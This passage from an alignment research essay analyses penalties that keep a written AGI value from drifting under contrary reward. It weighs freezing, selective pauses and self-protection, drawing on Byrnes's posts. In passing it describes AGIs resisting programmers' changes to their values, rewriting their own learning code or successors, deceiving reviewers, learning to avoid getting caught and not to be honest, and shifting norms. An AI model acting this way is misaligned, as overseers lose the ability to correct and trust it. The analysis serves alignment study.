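| 10 | 3.07 | −0.70 | 3.77 |
| 20 | 1.07 | −0.24 | 1.31 |

The protection is meant to produce these differences. A high value on flourishing would be little use if the system avoided every step that led to it. If reward is low only because coercing people brings more reward, 7.92 is a better guide than −1.8.

But suppose reward is low because the system keeps opening clinics that make their patients worse, and its concept of flourishing is active whenever it opens one. It will then also overvalue signing the lease and hiring the staff, so it will keep opening clinics. Explicit planning might reveal the problem, but the learned values would still favor opening more.

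This conflict arises even without shared weights. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* cites work by Anand and Precup showing that even a simple table of values can't both keep its old estimates and stay accurate under current conditions. Their method, PT-DQN, splits each value into a permanent part that changes slowly and a transient part that quickly learns corrections and then decays, and the agent acts on the sum of the two.

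For a written value, the programmers could fix the permanent part at 10. If the transient part decays at a rate of 0.9, in the same units as λ, it settles at −1.2 and the sum is 8.8. In this simple case the method is the same as a soft penalty, except that it stores the shift caused by reward as a separate number that the programmers can read. In PT-DQN the permanent part also learns, so the anchor would move.

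### Habits as well as desires

Desire learning also reduces the planning a system has to do, by filling the cache of habits that Byrnes mentions in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. A system that chooses among five actions at each of ten steps has nearly 10 million possible sequences. If it could use learned values to discard all but the best two actions at each step, it would have only 1,024 sequences to consider. Stopping desire learning altogether would leave the system without such shortcuts for any situation it met later.

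A soft penalty on one concept lets the system keep forming habits. But habits that lead to flourishing will inherit its inflated value, so the system may keep a wasteful routine because it leads to flourishing.

### Penalties that pile up

A single penalty with a fixed anchor doesn't get stiffer over time, but the total penalty does when programmers add more penalties. They might do this because they write more values, or because they remeasure the importances and add the new penalty to the old one instead of replacing it. Schwarz and colleagues warn that accumulated EWC penalties can over-constrain a network and make it worse at learning new tasks.

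In the earlier example, the night shift shares one weight with flourishing. The system values the night shift at 5 after the edit, but it turns out to be worth 1. With one EWC penalty as strong as the pull of experience, the system's value for the night shift falls only to 3. With two such penalties it stops at 3.7, and with ten at 4.6. With ten penalties, the system can learn almost nothing about night shifts, although nothing it needs to learn about them contradicts the value of flourishing.

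*NORACL* (Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this for a simple network that learns random associations under EWC. The network stores a share of new information proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of tasks so far, so it stores about a fiftieth of the new information in the fiftieth task. The paper's remedy is to add neurons when a layer runs out of room. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so they don't change the network's outputs at first, and their importance starts at zero, so they can learn freely.

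On ten tasks made by rearranging the pixels of handwritten digits, the growing network reached 79.4% accuracy with about 49,000 parameters, while a fixed network with 55,000 reached 73.3%. Over 50 such tasks, the growing network kept more of its capacity to learn than fixed networks did, but its accuracy still fell to about 48%. Making a network larger doesn't always help. On a set of photographs, increasing a fixed network from 82,000 to 1.5 million parameters made no real difference.

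Adding neurons would suit a written value less well than it suits a series of tasks. The penalty assigns no importance to new neurons, so the system could easily use them to learn that flourishing at a town meeting is worth 12 less than flourishing alone. Adding them would reduce the stiffness but also make the written value easier to cancel. Storing a gradient for each probe, or anchoring the probes' scores, would be a safer remedy because it leaves harmless changes to the shared weights unpenalized.

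### Corruption or correction?

In two hypothetical systems, programmers set a concept's value to 10, and a reward of −2 opposes it. In the first, they found the right concept, and reward is low because of a flaw that rewards coercion. In the second, they mistook "people smiling on video" for human flourishing, and reward is low because real people keep objecting to what the system does. The penalty holds both values at 8.8 because the update rule doesn't depend on why the reward is low.

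*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* notes that stability is different from never changing, and that penalties like EWC have no learned criterion for relaxing obsolete constraints. Such a criterion is especially hard to supply for a value that was set directly, because a system that learned it from reward would be using reward to judge whether reward should be trusted.

Choosing λ therefore amounts to placing a bet. Let q be the programmers' probability that 10 is the right value, and suppose that otherwise −2 is right. If the harm from a wrong value grows with the square of the error, the expected harm is

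q · (V − 10)² + (1 − q) · (V + 2)²

This is smallest when V = 10q − 2(1 − q). Setting that equal to the resting value gives

λ / p = q / (1 − q)

where p is the share of updates that bring contrary reward. In the running example λ is 0.9 and p is 0.1, so the penalty suits programmers who are 90% sure of what they wrote. Freezing the value suits only those who are certain. The stakes matter as well. If losing a good value would do nine times as much harm as keeping a bad one, the same penalty would be right for programmers who were only 50% sure.

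The protection doesn't loosen on its own as contrary evidence accumulates, because the penalty acts at every update and its total weight grows as fast as the evidence. A person who started out 90% sure that the value was right, by contrast, might reconsider after a thousand contrary experiences.

Researchers normally choose the strength by trial and error. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested five EWC strengths between 12 and 175 and found that 25 worked best. An AGI working in the real world has only one lifetime in which its strength can be tuned. And if the programmers chose the strength λ that earned the most reward, they would tend to set it to zero, since the written value exists to oppose reward. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the best design for an agent that keeps learning after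 pretraining depends on its situation, which is another reason not to copy a strength from elsewhere.

### Byrnes's two dilemmas

Byrnes's 2026 post *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* describes the underlying problem as a pair of dilemmas. One, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns a system that learns its gut reactions from labels for what is good or bad, or honest or dishonest. If the system keeps learning from new labels, something like a new technology will eventually put it in situations where the labels no longer match what people intended. If it stops learning from the labels, its understanding of the world will keep changing until its old reactions no longer mean what they did.

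His "value drift dilemma" is about convictions such as "torture is bad". If the designers don't lock these in, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do lock them in, they prevent moral growth and build something brittle that the same changes could break.

Byrnes finds all four outcomes intuitively unacceptable. He writes that he kept rejecting one approach because of one side of a dilemma, then its replacement because of the other side, until it seemed that no good solution could exist. He now regards both dilemmas as unavoidable and thinks humanity would face them even if AGI were impossible.

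If he has to choose, he leans toward continuing to update the reactions and leaving the values unlocked, as already happens in human life. He also thinks an AGI could use its own foresight to preserve the values that matter to it. In the plan he currently prefers, the AGI shares its analysis with people instead of acting alone. This would postpone some of the disruptive changes but not all of them, because he thinks careful philosophical thought alone could upset the AGI's concepts.

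A soft penalty on flourishing goes against this leaning for one value and follows it for the rest. How much that counts against the penalty depends on the reward function. Byrnes considers the reward function by far the most important thing for designers to get right, and he wants to base it on drives resembling human sympathy and the wish for approval. If that worked, reward that pushed against the value would more often be a correction, and a weak penalty would be enough. With a cruder reward function, the case for holding the value firmly is much stronger.

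### Must the good desire be simpler?

Byrnes rejected ordinary regularization as a remedy because he doubted that good desires are simpler than bad ones. His doubt was a response to John Wentworth's more hopeful "Alignment by Default" (2020), in which the intended desire is based on the system's model of human values. The bad alternative is to model how people collected the training data. This fits the data better but is more complicated, so adding noise to training might favor the intended desire.

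Byrnes expects a system to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them, because getting caught has an immediate effect on the other person. The learned desire would then be bad from the first update, and stopping early would preserve it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest.

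The objection is weaker against a drift penalty, which only has to keep a desire that the programmers have already written. Weight decay pulls weights toward zero. In the one-weight model with p at 0.1, weight decay with a strength of 0.9 would leave flourishing at −0.2, while a drift penalty of the same strength leaves it at 8.8. The difference comes entirely from the number the programmers supplied.

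This reply depends on the edit having set the right value. If the edit instead set a value on people seeming to flourish, a penalty would preserve it just as well. The objection also still applies to everything the system learns afterward. A desire not to get caught could grow strong enough to compete with the written value without changing it.

### Freezing, pausing and self-protection

Freezing the value completely would remove the need to choose a penalty strength, and no burst of contrary reward could change the value. But experience could never correct it either. The programmers could still record the prediction errors, so they would know that the rewards didn't match the value, but they would have to make any change themselves. Freezing the value also doesn't stop the concept it is attached to from changing.

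Selective pauses are meant to block bad lessons and let good ones through. If a detector blocked nine out of ten contrary updates, p would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and a λ of 0.9 would hold flourishing at 9.9 instead of 8.8. A pause and a penalty can therefore be used together, with the penalty limiting the effect of contrary updates that the detector misses.

But pauses can also block corrections. Byrnes compares them to what the writer Scott Alexander calls a trapped prior. If the idea of a spider causes strong fear, a person may treat the fear as evidence of danger, and thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not reduce it. Similarly, a system that had learned to fear town meetings might never find out that they were harmless.

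In 2025, Byrnes partly credited selective pauses for the fact that people stay kind when nobody is watching. His example was a person who turns down a trivial benefit because getting it would mean destroying a distant planet of happy aliens. By 2026 he thought he had overstated the connection. He now says the important thing in that example is that the person's reward depends on believing the aliens are happy. Pausing updates alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and a ruthless AGI that was merely averse to getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

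An agent could also guard its values itself. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* mentions that, besides avoiding certain experiences, the agent might change its own learning rates, create a successor with different learning code, or build a button that lets it inspect and undo desire updates. Unlike a penalty, an intelligent agent could examine why a reward was low. It might also see that praise came from frightened people and refuse to learn from it.

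An agent that protects its values would protect bad ones as carefully as good ones, and which values those were might depend on the order of its training or even on a random seed. A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that such an agent would need a decent starting point and some motivation to defer to human feedback, so that it didn't just defend whatever concepts it started with.

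Foresight might not be enough, even for an AGI with good values. Byrnes debates with himself about an AGI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to follow social norms. His pessimistic side fears that the AGI would gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted, as human culture has drifted without anyone planning it. His optimistic side replies that a single AGI could notice the pattern and object to it. He concludes that the danger is real but avoidable in principle.

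Self-protection also affects whether the programmers can loosen a penalty later. If a system values flourishing at 8.8 and knows that a weaker penalty would reduce this to 4, it has a reason to resist the change. The programmers should decide when they would loosen the penalty, and test that they can, before the system is able to stop them.

### Signs that the strength is wrong

The size of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss is easy to track. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), a ratio of about 1 to 10,000 showed that an EWC penalty had no effect, because the researchers had computed the importances after training converged. *Scaling Up RL* describes the opposite problem, in which a penalty increasingly dominates the loss and the model's updates shrink.

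A tiny penalty on a written value could mean that the importances are close to zero, that no reward opposes the value, or that a negative value on town meetings has already canceled it. The programmers could lower the probe scores by 1 in a copy of the system to check that the penalty responds. They would then need to score whole thoughts to check for cancellation.

A value can fall for more than one reason. With λ at 0.9, flourishing settles near 3.7 if every update brings a mild contrary reward that supports −2, or if one update in ten supports about −53. The programmers should therefore record how often reward opposes the value separately from how strongly it does so. A long project might need only a temporary increase in λ, while rare but severe opposition is a reason to investigate the experiences that produced it. Schwarz and colleagues suggest using changes in reward statistics to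 detect when an agent has started a new task, and the programmers could also use those changes to decide when to check the written value.

To check whether the protection is making the system rigid, the programmers could teach it similar new lessons at regular intervals and see whether each takes longer than the last. Raghunathan and colleagues use two internal signs that a layer is full: nearly all its neurons produce independent patterns of activity, and most of its weights matter more for the current task than weights typically did in the past. If both appear, a more precise penalty may help more than a weaker one.

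None of these measurements shows whether reward is corrupting the value or correcting it. To find out, people would have to review the contrary experiences. Suppose they review 50 and judge that 45 exploited a flaw in the reward function and 5 were fair complaints. Those odds of 9 to 1 match a λ of 0.9. If a later review finds 25 of each, the odds are even, the matching λ is 0.1, and flourishing would settle at 4. Removing the exploits from training would be better, but people can review only a small sample, and a capable system might deceive them about what happened.

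The programmers can loosen the protection by lowering λ or moving the anchor. Ackermann and colleagues compared similar options for language models. Gradually weakening the KL penalty worked noticeably better than keeping it constant, but resetting the reference worked better still. For a written value, lowering λ has the advantage of being reversible. If the programmers reduce λ to 0.1, let the value settle at 4, and then change their minds, restoring λ to 0.9 brings the value back to 8.8. If they had moved the anchor to 4, restoring λ would leave the value at 3.4.
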